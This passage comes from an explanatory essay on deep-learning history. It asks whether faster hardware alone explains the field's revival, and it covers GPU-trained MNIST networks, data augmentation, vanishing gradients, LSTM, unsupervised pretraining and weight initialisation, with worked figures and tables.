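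SPERT-2 is the best example of special hardware raising the limit on training, but a factor of 64 was small compared with what AlexNet needed. One board working at full speed would have taken 23 years to do AlexNet's arithmetic, and all 35 together about eight months. The advantage was also temporary. If ordinary computers doubled in power every year, as Moravec estimated for the 1990s, they would catch up with a 64-fold lead in six years. LeCun writes that within two years, reprogrammable chips that anyone could buy were running convolutional networks as fast as ANNA.

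Moravec had seen the same pattern in robotics, where by the time special-purpose vision computers were usable, ordinary ones were as powerful and cheaper. According to McLellan, Intel soon added similar parallel arithmetic to its standard processors to help them play video, and neural-network researchers could simply wait a few years for their programs to run faster.

GPUs did not have this problem because they already had a market in computer games, so manufacturers could keep improving them without any customers in AI. LeCun attributes the success of GPUs to their wide availability, their flexibility and the good software that came with them. Sevilla and colleagues note that, before AlexNet, other researchers had trained convolutional networks on GPUs by 2006 and support vector machines by 2008. The hardware that eventually raised the limit was therefore on sale, at a price an individual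 laboratory could afford, for several years before most of the field took an interest.

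## Did the old methods succeed when they were run on fast hardware?

In 2010 a Swiss group trained plain multilayer perceptrons on a graphics card, and the best one misread 0.35% of the MNIST test digits, the lowest published error rate at the time. The group used backpropagation much as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had described it in 1986, without convolution or unsupervised pretraining. The old methods therefore succeeded on handwritten digits when run on fast hardware, as the strong form of the compute-bottleneck thesis predicts. But the group also trained on distorted copies of the digits, and this newer technique seems to account for more of the improvement than the size of the networks does.

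### Plain networks on a graphics card

By 2010 the leading methods on MNIST had become complicated. Some combined convolutional networks with pretraining, and others combined neural networks with support vector machines. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether this complexity was necessary, and why nobody had trained a very large plain network instead. They thought one reason was that deep plain networks had at first seemed no better than shallow ones, and another was that hundreds of passes through MNIST with a large network could take an ordinary processor weeks or months.

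The group, which included Schmidhuber, trained five networks with two to nine hidden layers. Each network took a 29 × 29 pixel image of a digit as input and had ten output units. Each unit converted its total input a into the output 1.7159 × tanh(0.6666a), a function the group took from the 1998 paper on LeNet-5. This function is S-shaped like the logistic function, but its maximum slope is 1.14 rather than 0.25, so the error signal can pass back through more layers before fading.

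The starting weights were random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05. The program adjusted the weights after every image, at first by 0.001 times the gradient. After each pass through the training set, it multiplied this factor by a constant slightly below one, until the factor reached 0.000001.

All five networks ran on a GTX 280, a graphics card that did the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the computer's main processor. The largest network trained for nearly five days, and would have needed more than six months on the main processor alone.

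| Units in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network made 35 errors on the 10,000 test digits, and its second choice was correct in 30 of them. The previous record of 39 errors belonged to a convolutional network with pretraining. A difference of four errors could easily be chance. Matching the record with a plain network is more telling, because the plain network that Simard and colleagues trained in 2003 had made about 70 errors.

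Making the network nine times as large only reduced the errors from 49 to 35. Adding layers did not reliably help, since the network with nine hidden layers did slightly worse than the one with four, even though it had more weights. The paper gives one result for each design, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected the best future methods to combine the two.

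### What was not from 1986

A network with 12 million weights could easily memorise 60,000 digits. To prevent this, the group distorted the whole training set in a new way before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Making extra training examples this way is called data augmentation.

Researchers were already training networks on distorted images in the 1990s. The Bell Laboratories group trained LeNet-5 on distorted digits, and Simard and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Yaeger, Lyon and Webb on handwritten characters. The usual distortions were affine, meaning they shifted, rotated, stretched or slanted the whole image. In 2003 Simard and colleagues added elastic distortions, which bend different parts of a digit in different directions.

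To make an elastic distortion, the program first gives every pixel a random horizontal and vertical displacement. It then replaces each displacement with a weighted average of those around it, so that neighbouring pixels move together, and multiplies the result by a number that sets the strength of the distortion. With too little averaging the image becomes noise, and with too much the whole digit slides to one side.

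A displaced pixel usually lands between four pixels of the original image, so the program has to estimate its brightness. Suppose the two pixels above the landing point have brightness 3 and 7, the two below have 5 and 9, and the point lies three quarters of the way across and halfway down. Going three quarters of the way from 3 to 7 gives 6, and from 5 to 9 gives 8. The new brightness is halfway between these, which is 7.

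Choosing the distortions takes some human judgement, because they must not turn one digit into another. Cireşan and colleagues rotated or slanted most digits by up to 15 degrees, but 1s and 7s by only half as much, since the two look alike.

Two sets of experiments show how much distorting the training images reduced errors. In 2003, a plain network with one hidden layer of 800 units misread 1.6% of the test digits without distortion, 1.1% with affine distortions and 0.7% with elastic ones. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, trained seven networks of that size from different starting weights. The networks' error rates ranged from 1.72% to 1.91% without distortion and from 0.62% to 0.72% with it. On average, distortion removed 111 of 180 errors, and the much larger network of 2010 removed only another 34.

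Cireşan and colleagues did not report how their largest network performs without distortion, but they wrote that distortion was essential to keep such networks from overfitting. The nearest comparison is a network that Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained in 2007, the largest plain one before 2010. It misread 1% of the digits without using any knowledge specific to digits, though it did use pretraining and passed its output to a second classifier.

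These results only partly support the strong form of the thesis. With only the methods of 1986 and a faster machine, small plain networks still have error rates of 1.6% to 1.9%. But distortion also depends on computing power, because it supplies new examples only if the machine can process them. The largest network trained on more than 80 million distorted digits, all made from the same 60,000 labelled ones.

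In 2003, Simard and colleagues' convolutional network, trained with affine distortions, misread 0.6% of the test digits, compared with 0.8% for LeNet-5. They thought their networks might have done better than earlier ones because faster hardware allowed more passes through the training data, or because they measured error with cross-entropy, which made their networks learn faster.

### Training the 2010 network in the 1990s

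According to the 2011 paper on committees, training one of the largest networks took more than 10¹⁵ weight updates. At about six FLOP per update, that is at least 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 2,000 times the training compute of LeNet-5 but only about an eightieth of AlexNet's. A workstation running at 10 MFLOPS would have taken 19 years, so one that started in 1991 would have finished in 2010.

The group's other figures support this estimate. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that processor cores had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tested plain networks on MNIST. Multiplying 114.5 hours by 40, for the graphics card's speed advantage, and by 20, for the slower cores, gives more than ten years.

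Researchers in the 1990s could have come fairly close to this result, though they could not have run the full experiment on one workstation. The largest network's error had already fallen below 1% after 20 to 30 passes, which would have taken the same workstation three to five months. Cireşan and colleagues also averaged the outputs of seven networks with 800 hidden units each, trained on distorted digits that had first been stretched or squeezed to different widths. This committee had an error rate of 0.43%. If 300 passes were enough, seven workstations, each training one network, could have produced it in about three months.

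Convolution reached the same accuracy with much less computation. The convolutional network of 2003 had an error rate of 0.4% after training that would have taken a 10-MFLOPS workstation about a month. The plain network of 2010 made five fewer errors with about 200 times as much computation. McCarthy would have expected a better design to save computation in this way, but this design dates from 1989, so a defender of the strong form can count it among the old methods.

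Computers of the 1990s could have handled the distortions. In 2010 an ordinary processor needed 93 seconds to distort all 60,000 digits, so one twenty times slower would have needed about half an hour for each pass. Researchers in the 1990s lacked the idea of elastic distortion and any evidence that months of training would improve the results. Both are easier to get when a machine can finish an experiment overnight.

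### Convolutional networks on GPUs

Researchers had begun to run convolutional networks on graphics cards several years earlier. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, computed each convolutional layer as one large matrix multiplication. With a standard library for such multiplications, an ordinary processor ran the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as before. Their GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast, so at that point a graphics card was only a little faster than an ordinary processor running well-written software.

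GPUs were at first difficult to use for neural networks because programmers had to express a network as a series of operations for drawing pictures. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let them write programs for its GPUs in a language similar to C. Scherer, Schulz and Behnke used it to train convolutional networks about a hundred times faster, as they reported in *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*.

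The Swiss group published its own version in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011). It ran 10 to 60 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU, with the largest networks gaining most. One of these took 35 minutes on the GPU to go through the training images once, and more than 35 hours on a CPU. The main change from LeNet-5 was max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block of a feature map instead of the average. The networks had neither the rectified linear units nor the dropout that AlexNet used a year later.

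A year later the group came close to repeating the LeNet-5 experiment on modern hardware. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber trained a network with two convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and one fully connected layer before the output. They trained it for about 800 passes through distorted MNIST digits, which took 14 hours. Five such networks misread 0.47% of the test digits on average, compared with 0.8% for LeNet-5 trained with distortions.

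Going by its published design, this network had about 1.9 million connections, between five and six times as many as LeNet-5. Training it therefore took roughly 5.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about 200 times as much as training LeNet-5, and would have taken 21 months on a 10-MFLOPS workstation. Cireşan and colleagues then averaged the outputs of 35 such networks, trained on digits of different widths, and reduced the error to 0.23%, close to the human error rate, which they put at about 0.2%. With error rates this low, researchers could no longer use MNIST to tell whether a larger network was better.

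### From digits to photographs

MNIST is an easy test in other ways too. Each image contains one complete digit, centred on a plain background, and there are only ten classes. The Swiss group therefore had to succeed on harder images to show that fast hardware would help on other tasks.

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues organised a contest with 51,840 images of German road signs, taken from ten hours of video filmed from a car, and described it in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). The images varied in lighting and size, and some were blurred or showed partly hidden signs. The first stage ran online in January 2011, and the final took place at a conference in San Jose that year.

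Convolutional networks did best in both stages, but the first stage was very close. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* lists the Swiss group first, with 98.98% of signs correct. The network described in Sermanet and LeCun's *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks* (2011) came second with 98.97%. Judging by its name, the winning entry combined a convolutional network with hand-designed measurements of edge directions, so it did not rely on learned features alone.

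For the final, the Swiss group used a committee of 25 convolutional networks, which it trained in 37 hours on four GPUs. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results* lists these scores:

| Entry | Signs correct |
|---|---|
| Swiss group, committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% |
| Human performance | 98.84% |
| Sermanet and LeCun, convolutional network | 98.31% |
| Random forests (many decision trees that vote) | 96.14% |

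Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) calls this the first superhuman result in a controlled contest of visual pattern recognition. But the task was much narrower than driving. The signs had already been located and cropped from the video frames, so the programs only had to choose among 43 types. In one of the human tests, 32 people each classified 400 of these cropped images, without the context a driver would have.

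The Swiss group also won a contest in reading handwritten Chinese characters, according to Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2012). In the paper on committees of convolutional networks from the same year, the group trained on nearly 940,000 images of 3,755 different characters and reached an error rate of 6.5%, compared with 10.0% for the best earlier method. One pass through these images took 3.4 hours on a GPU. The group estimated that training would have taken more than a year on an ordinary processor. This is good evidence for the weak form of the thesis, since the group had plenty of labelled data and still could hardly have trained the network without a GPU. But each image was only 48 × 48 pixels and contained a single character.

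The closest thing to ordinary photographs in these experiments was CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and planes. The objects appear in many positions against varied backgrounds, but the pictures have only 32 × 32 pixels. In 2011 the Swiss group tried to improve its results on them in two ways:

| Feature maps per layer | Random shifts of the training images | Time per pass (seconds) | Test error |
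|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 93 | 28.9% |
| 100 | Up to 5% | 111 | 20.3% |
| 200 | Up to 5% | 248 | 19.9% |
| 300 | Up to 5% | 532 | 19.5% |
| 400 | Up to 5% | 875 | 19.5% |

Shifting the images reduced the error by more than eight percentage points and made each pass only a fifth longer. A larger network, which took nearly eight times as long per pass, reduced the error by less than one point. With only 50,000 labelled pictures to train on, the network apparently needed more varied examples much more than extra units.

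By 2012 the group had reduced the error on CIFAR-10 to 11.2% with eight deeper networks and a wider range of distortions. This was far better than the previous record of 18.5%, but Cireşan and colleagues noted that people could easily identify almost all the pictures the networks got wrong.

They nevertheless drew a conclusion close to the strong form of the thesis. Gradient descent had a reputation for failing in networks with many layers, but they wrote that computers had become fast enough for it to work, provided there was enough labelled data. They estimated that a 2011 processor was more than 60,000 times as fast as one from the early 1990s, and that a GPU was another 50 to 100 times faster. Together these make a factor of three to six million, in line with Hinton's "millions".

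None of these experiments used a set of photographs as large and varied as ImageNet, so they cannot show that the methods of 1990 would have worked on it. AlexNet had fast hardware and more than a million labelled photographs, but it also used rectified linear units and dropout, so its success does not show how well an older design would have done.

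## Were vanishing gradients a barrier that faster machines could not remove?

A faster machine can adjust a network's weights more often, but each adjustment depends on an error signal that travels back from the output and can fade to almost nothing in a network with many layers. Extra speed can make up for this fading over five to nine layers, the depth of the largest networks that Cireşan and colleagues trained, but not over the hundreds of steps that may separate a cause from its effect in speech or text. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, worked out why the signal fades. By 1995 he and his supervisor, Schmidhuber, had a solution that ran on the computers of the time.

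### Why the error signal fades or explodes

Take a network with one unit in each layer. Unit k multiplies the output of the unit below it by a weight wₖ and passes the result, aₖ, through a function f. Backpropagation computes an error signal δₖ for each unit, which is the rate at which the error changes with aₖ. By the chain rule,

δₖ = f′(aₖ) × wₖ₊₁ × δₖ₊₁

where f′(aₖ) is the slope of the function at aₖ. In the worked example with hidden units A and B, the factor for A was 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. A deeper network repeats this step at every layer, so the signal that reaches the first layer is the output's signal multiplied by one such factor, slope times weight, for each layer in between.

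The logistic function's slope never exceeds 0.25, so ten layers with weights near 1 leave at most 0.25¹⁰ of the error signal, or about one millionth. If each layer instead multiplies the signal by 1.5, 50 layers make it about 640 million times as large, and a single step of gradient descent can move the weights far from any useful setting. Over many layers or time steps, only factors extremely close to 1 avoid both problems. After 1,000 steps, a factor of 0.99 leaves 0.00004 of the signal, while a factor of 1.01 makes it 21,000 times as large.

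Larger weights are not a reliable remedy. Hochreiter points out in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* that a logistic unit's factor (the weight times the slope of the unit's curve) stays below 1 unless the weight is larger than 4, and a weight that large tends to push the unit onto the flat part of its curve. Suppose a unit has an input of 0.5 and no bias. With a weight of 2, its total is 1, the slope there is 0.197, and the factor is 0.39. With a weight of 8, the total is 4, the slope falls to 0.018, and the factor is only 0.14.

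### Networks that run through time

NETtalk took seven letters as input at a time and could not use anything outside that window. A recurrent network has no fixed window. Its hidden units receive their own previous outputs along with each new input, so they can in principle carry information forward indefinitely. The training program treats each time step as a separate layer, with the same weights in every layer, so a sequence of 1,000 steps becomes a network 1,000 layers deep.

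With many hidden units, the single weight becomes a matrix W. Each step back in time multiplies the list of error signals by the transpose of W, and then each entry by the slope at that unit. Let s be the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch any list of numbers, and let γ be the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 0.25 for the logistic function and 1 for tanh. After q steps back, the error signal is at most (γs)^q times its original size. If γs is below 1, the signal must vanish. It can explode only if γs is above 1, and even then it may not, because many units may be on flat parts of their curves.

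Hochreiter gives a similar limit in terms of the largest weight, w. For n logistic units, the signal from one unit to another after q steps is at most n × (nw/4)^q times its original size. With ten units and no weight above 0.2, this limit halves at every step and is about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ after 100 steps.

Hochreiter first set out this analysis in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) summarises it and explains why larger steps do not help. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every moment, so the gradient for each weight adds up contributions from the recent and distant past. A larger step magnifies both equally, so the recent past still dominates. In an ordinary layered network, a researcher could at least give the first layer larger steps than the last, but a recurrent network has only one set of weights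 to adjust.

### Failure at ten steps

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used a task with only two training sequences to measure the effect. One began and ended with the symbol x, the other began and ended with y, and the symbols in between were identical. A network had to remember the first symbol to predict the last.

| Method | Delay in steps | Successful runs | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 78% | 1,043,000 |
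| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 0% | More than 5,000,000 |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 0% | More than 5,000,000 |
| Sequence chunker | 100 | 33% | 32,400 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100% | 5,040 |

Backpropagation through time is the layer-per-step method described above. Real-time recurrent learning computes essentially the same gradient in a different order, and the first row shows its best result at that delay.

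Hochreiter and Schmidhuber stopped the failed runs at 5 million sequences because computing time was limited, so a supporter of the compute-bottleneck thesis could say they stopped too soon. At a delay of ten steps, the network had only 144 weights, and training it on 5 million sequences took at most about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, less than training the zip-code network took.

The network had one hidden unit that fed back to itself, with a starting weight between −0.2 and 0.2. At first, each step back in time therefore shrank the gradient at least twentyfold, and the six extra steps from a delay of four to a delay of ten shrank it by a further factor of at least 64 million. If the number of training sequences needed grew in proportion, a delay of ten would have taken roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly more than training AlexNet took. A delay of twenty would have needed about ten trillion times as many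 sequences as a delay of ten.

This probably overstates the computation needed, because the signal fades more slowly if the weight grows during training. But the calculation also leaves out rounding. A standard 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, so adding less than about 10⁻¹⁷ to a weight of 0.2 does not change it. If the signal shrinks twentyfold at each step, it falls to that size after about 13 steps. Beyond that, a faster machine would only repeat additions that leave the weight unchanged.

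Ten steps was roughly the limit in other experiments too. In a popular test, networks learned to predict strings of letters from an artificial grammar, which required remembering a letter over gaps of about nine steps or more. Some of the older methods solved it in some runs, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber thought slightly longer gaps would have made it almost impossible for those methods.

### Why a reliable memory hides its own past

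In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (1994), Bengio, Simard and Frasconi independently reached the same result and added a proof about memory. They tested a network on the simplest memory task, storing one bit. The first few inputs of each sequence determined its class, the rest were random noise, and the network had to output the class at the end.

Bengio and colleagues' smallest network was a single tanh unit that fed back to itself with a weight w. If w is greater than 1, the unit has two stable states, one positive and one negative. A strong input can push it into either, and it then stays there as long as the noise is weak. This network can therefore do the task, but gradient descent often failed to find the solution. On 20-step sequences whose first three steps carried the information, training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or w started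 small. In another experiment, they started w at 1.25, which already gave the unit two stable states, so training only had to find suitable values for the first inputs. Even so, training became extremely difficult as they lengthened the sequences.

When w is 1.25, the stable states are at about 0.71 and −0.71. The slope of tanh there is 0.495, so each step back multiplies the error signal by 1.25 × 0.495 = 0.62, and after 17 steps only about 0.0003 of it remains. Raising w to 2 makes the memory harder to disturb, but the factor falls to 0.17, and less than a trillionth of the signal remains after 17 steps.

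Bengio and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies to any network that stores information in stable states of this kind. A stable state removes noise by pulling nearby states towards itself. The same pull removes the effect of any small earlier change, which is the effect the gradient measures. The longer the network holds the bit securely, the closer the gradient gets to zero. If small changes instead grow over time, gradients do not vanish, but noise can erase the memory. Bengio and Frasconi conclude in *Credit Assignment through Time* that one of these two conditions must hold.

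Bengio and colleagues stressed that gradient descent becomes less efficient as the delay grows, but the proof does not show that training is impossible. They also stressed that starting with short sequences could quickly bring a network close to the right weights, though this only works if the task has short examples. Another method they tried was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the weights and sometimes accepts a worse result. It did well on all three of their test problems but took about ten times as much training as the other methods, so extra computation did help in this case.

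In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber succeeded with an even cruder search. They chose all the weights at random, tested the network, and started again if it failed. On one of the same problems, with sequences of 500 to 600 steps, this took an average of 718 attempts, or 22 with a network of only three weights. Bengio told them that guessing might do worse with other kinds of noise or other ways of presenting the inputs.

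Tasks with long delays are therefore hard for gradient descent in particular. If enough settings of the weights solve such a task, a fast machine can find one by guessing. But guessing is impractical when a task needs many weights or very precise ones, as most useful tasks do.

### How LSTM keeps the signal alive

Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a recurrent network built from memory cells. Each cell holds a number s, which it updates by addition:

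s(t) = s(t − 1) + i(t) × g(t)

Here g(t) is the new information and i(t) is the input gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step. When the gate is close to 0, s barely changes. A second gate controls how much of the stored value reaches the rest of the network. If s(t − 1) rises by a small amount, s(t) rises by the same amount, so the factor for each step back is exactly 1. An error signal inside the cell is therefore as strong after 1,000 steps as after one.

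A plain unit that adds its input to its previous value has the same factor. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explain that this is not enough because, without gates, a single incoming weight has to let in the inputs worth storing and also keep out everything that arrives later. Training therefore pushes the weight in conflicting directions. The gates learn when to store a value and when to release it.

LSTM also avoids the dilemma of 1994, because its memory does not depend on a stable state. A cell neither removes nor amplifies noise that gets into it, so the input gate has to keep noise out.

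In a harder version of the first-and-last-symbol task, random symbols filled the gap. When the gap grew from about 50 steps to about 1,000, the number of training sequences LSTM needed rose only from 30,000 to 49,000, even though the network also grew from 364 weights to 6,064.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also designed a task that random guessing could not solve in reasonable time. The network read a sequence of random numbers between −1 and 1, two of which were marked, and had to give the sum of those two at the end. With sequences of at least 1,000 steps, LSTM learned the task after an average of 853,000 training sequences. Judging by its published design, the network had 93 weights, so training took about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or 14 hours on a 10-MFLOPS workstation. Even Epoch AI's much higher estimate for the 1997 LSTM work comes to little more than a month on such a machine.

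LSTM does about as much arithmetic per weight and time step as backpropagation through time. Yet on computers of the same period, it learned to bridge gaps of 1,000 time steps, while the older methods failed at ten. This counts heavily against the strong form of the compute-bottleneck thesis, which implies that new methods should gain little on old machines.

LSTM was not the only method to do this. The sequence chunker in the table, which Schmidhuber invented earlier, in 1991, is a stack of recurrent networks. Each network learns to predict its next input and passes on only the inputs it failed to predict, so the upper networks see a much shorter sequence. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (Schmidhuber, 2013) reports that such a stack bridged 1,200 steps in 1993. But no network can predict random symbols, so a gap filled with them does not get shorter,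 and the chunker failed on the task that used them.

### The wait for speech and handwriting

LSTM solved the problem of long delays in artificial tasks by 1997 but took much longer to become useful. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, dates its first successful use on speech to 2004. In 2009 LSTM networks won three contests in reading connected handwriting, in French, Farsi and Arabic. Stacked LSTM networks set a record on TIMIT, a standard speech recognition test, in 2013. Google adopted LSTM for speech recognition on Android phones in 2015, and both Google and Facebook used it for translation by 2017.

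Schmidhuber attributes part of the delay to hardware. He writes that after his group's language experiments of the early 2000s, computation "still had to get 1000 times cheaper" before LSTM could take over translation. That figure agrees with his rule that the price of computation falls tenfold every five years. By the same rule, computation was about 250 times cheaper when LSTM won the handwriting contests than in 1997.

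But the method changed during those years too. In 1999 and 2000, Schmidhuber's group added a forget gate, which lets a cell clear its stored value, and people went on to use this version. In 2006 the group published connectionist temporal classification, a way to train a network on, for example, a recording and its transcript without anyone marking where each sound begins. The networks that won in 2009 used it. Hardware therefore cannot account for the whole twelve years, because a technique behind the first contest wins did not exist for at least nine of them.

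These dates are Schmidhuber's own, but the handwriting results are hard to dispute because the organisers kept the test sets secret. The history of LSTM fits the weak form of the thesis well. A better algorithm let networks learn across long delays on slow computers, and practical use then had to wait for faster machines and further improvements to the method.

### How many layers could speed buy?

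Ordinary layered networks carry the signal over a much shorter distance. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 21 months before 2010. If each added layer needs four times as many training steps to make up for a fourfold loss of signal, that growth would allow one extra layer every three and a half years.

| Added layers or time steps | Signal left | Years of growth needed |
|---|---|---|
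| 5 | 1/1,024 | 17.5 |
| 10 | About 10⁻⁶ | 35 |
| 20 | About 10⁻¹² | 70 |
| 100 | About 10⁻⁶⁰ | 350 |

At this rate, the roughly four-million-fold gain in speed between the zip-code network and AlexNet would buy 11 layers.

This is only an illustration, because the factor need not be one quarter. Signals reach each unit along many paths and add up, tanh has a steeper slope than the logistic function, and the weights change during training. The number of training steps need not rise in proportion to the shrinkage either, since larger steps for the early layers can partly offset it. A network may also do well before its first layer has learned much, if the later layers can use that layer's output.

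The factor can be far above one quarter, as it was in the networks of 2010. In the nine-layer network that Cireşan and colleagues trained, each hidden unit sent its output to 1,000 units in the layer above, through random starting weights between −0.05 and 0.05, which have a typical size of 0.029. Contributions with random signs partly cancel, so 1,000 of them add up to only about √1,000 times the size of one, and 0.029 × √1,000 is 0.91. Multiplying this by the activation function's maximum slope of 1.14 gives a factor of 1.04 per layer, or somewhat less in practice, because few units are at their steepest point.

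At the start of training, the signal was thus close to full strength in every layer. With logistic units and the same weights, each gap between layers would have multiplied the signal by at most 0.23, and less than a hundred-thousandth of it would have crossed the eight gaps between the nine hidden layers. The choice of function and starting weights had already prevented most of the fading, so this network's success does not show that speed overcame a severely faded signal.

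Moderately deep networks did not always require a fast machine. Schmidhuber notes that Alexey Ivakhnenko described a network with eight layers in 1971. Ivakhnenko's method trained the layers one at a time, statistically fitting each to the correct answers, so no error signal had to pass through the whole network.

James Martens used extra computation in another way in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (2010). His method uses curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. Where the gradient is tiny, the curvature is often tiny too, and dividing the gradient by the curvature can still give a useful step. If both are one millionth, for example, the step is 1. Each step takes far more arithmetic than a step of gradient descent, but the method trained deep networks from random starting weights, without pretraining.

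In 1994 Bengio and colleagues had tried a method that needed less computation and corrected for the curvature of each weight separately. It consistently did better than plain backpropagation, but it still got worse as the delay grew. In 2011 Martens and Ilya Sutskever applied the more computationally demanding method to recurrent networks and solved artificial tasks with long delays on which standard training had failed. Gates were therefore not the only solution, and networks could learn across longer delays when researchers used more computing power to run a better optimiser. This required a change of method, so it does not support the strong form of the thesis.

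Whether faster machines could have overcome vanishing gradients under plain gradient descent depends on the depth of the network. AlexNet has eight layers of weights, and faster machines could plausibly have brought the older methods to that depth, especially with tanh units and sensible starting weights. For recurrent networks learning across delays of a hundred steps or more, no realistic gain in speed would have been enough. A year after AlexNet's victory, in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (2013), Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio were still trying to understand vanishing and exploding gradients better.

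## Which algorithmic fixes did the revival need?

Between 2006 and 2015, researchers introduced six changes that made deep networks easier to train: unsupervised pretraining, a rule for the size of the starting weights, rectified linear units, dropout, batch normalisation and residual connections. None of the six was indispensable, because several of them keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. AlexNet had only two of them, rectified linear units and dropout, and both had forerunners by 1990. The compute-bottleneck thesis depends on whether researchers had overlooked such ideas or needed fast computers to see their value.

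### Unsupervised pretraining

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained a deep network one layer at a time. They treated each pair of neighbouring layers as a restricted Boltzmann machine, which learns to reconstruct its own input:

1. The program presents an image v and switches each hidden unit on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the unit's weighted inputs. This gives a pattern h.
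2. It runs the same weights in reverse to reconstruct the image as v′, and then computes a new hidden pattern h′ from the reconstruction.
3. It changes the weight between pixel i and hidden unit j in proportion to vᵢhⱼ − v′ᵢh′ⱼ.

If a pixel and a hidden unit are on together for the real image but not for the reconstruction, the weight between them rises. After training a layer, the program freezes its weights and feeds the activity of its hidden units to the next layer. Only the top layer of this network uses labels.

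The network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. After the layer-by-layer stage, which took a few hours per layer on a 3 GHz processor, it misclassified 2.49% of the MNIST test digits. Hinton and his co-authors then adjusted all the layers together, which reduced the error to 1.25% after about a week of total training. The best plain networks trained with backpropagation had error rates of 1.51% and 1.53%, and a support vector machine had reached 1.4%. The difference between 1.25% and 1.51% is 26 of the 10,000 test digits. The pretrained network also had about three times as many weights as the plain ones.

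Hinton and colleagues argued that learning from images lets a network use more weights without overfitting, because an image contains far more information than its label. A label for one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits, so MNIST's 60,000 labels provide at most about 200,000 bits for setting 1.7 million weights.

Nobody could have used this method in 1990, because Hinton did not publish the shortcut in steps 2 and 3 until 2002. Even with the shortcut, the whole training run would have taken about seven months or more on a 10-MFLOPS workstation, because it required at least 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, at six FLOP per weight per image.

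Researchers dropped pretraining within a few years because purely supervised training caught up. In 2010, the Swiss group's plain network set the MNIST record without pretraining. Schmidhuber (2021) recalls that a reviewer called the result a "wake-up call to the machine learning community".

For a while pretraining still seemed necessary when labels were scarce. In slides from May 2008, LeCun reported that supervised deep networks already outperformed shallow methods on tasks with many labelled examples. But LeCun (2009), in *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, wrote that they failed on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories with only 30 training images for each.

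By November 2011 his own group had largely removed this exception. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016), written in 2011 but not released for five years, compared the two approaches on Caltech-101. The best pretrained system recognised 70.6% of the test images. A simpler network that started from random weights and learned only from labels recognised 69%, with far less computation. But a network with the best system's more complicated units recognised only 64.3% without pretraining, which Jarrett and colleagues attributed to poor starting weights.

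### How large should the starting weights be?

If pretraining helped mainly by providing good starting weights, a way of choosing them with less computation might work as well. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, derived such a method from the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the signals in each layer.

Suppose a unit adds up n inputs x, each multiplied by a random weight w with an average of zero. If the weights and inputs are independent of one another, the variance of the total y is

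Var[y] = n × Var[w] × E[x²]

where E[x²] is the average squared input. Near zero, tanh has a slope of about 1, so early in training each unit passes on roughly the total it receives. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by n × Var[w]. On the way back, a unit's error signal is a sum over the units it feeds, so the same formula applies with the number of outgoing connections in place of n. To keep both signals steady, Var[w] would have to equal both 1/n_in and 1/n_out, where n_in is the number of units below and n_out the number above. Glorot and Bengio compromised:

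Var[w] = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

Researchers had usually drawn initial weights evenly from between −1/√n and 1/√n. These weights have a variance of 1/(3n), so the variance of the error signal falls to a third at each layer. Across the four gaps between five hidden layers it falls to 1/81, which leaves the signal at a ninth of its original size. This fading is much milder than in recurrent networks, but it occurs before training starts.

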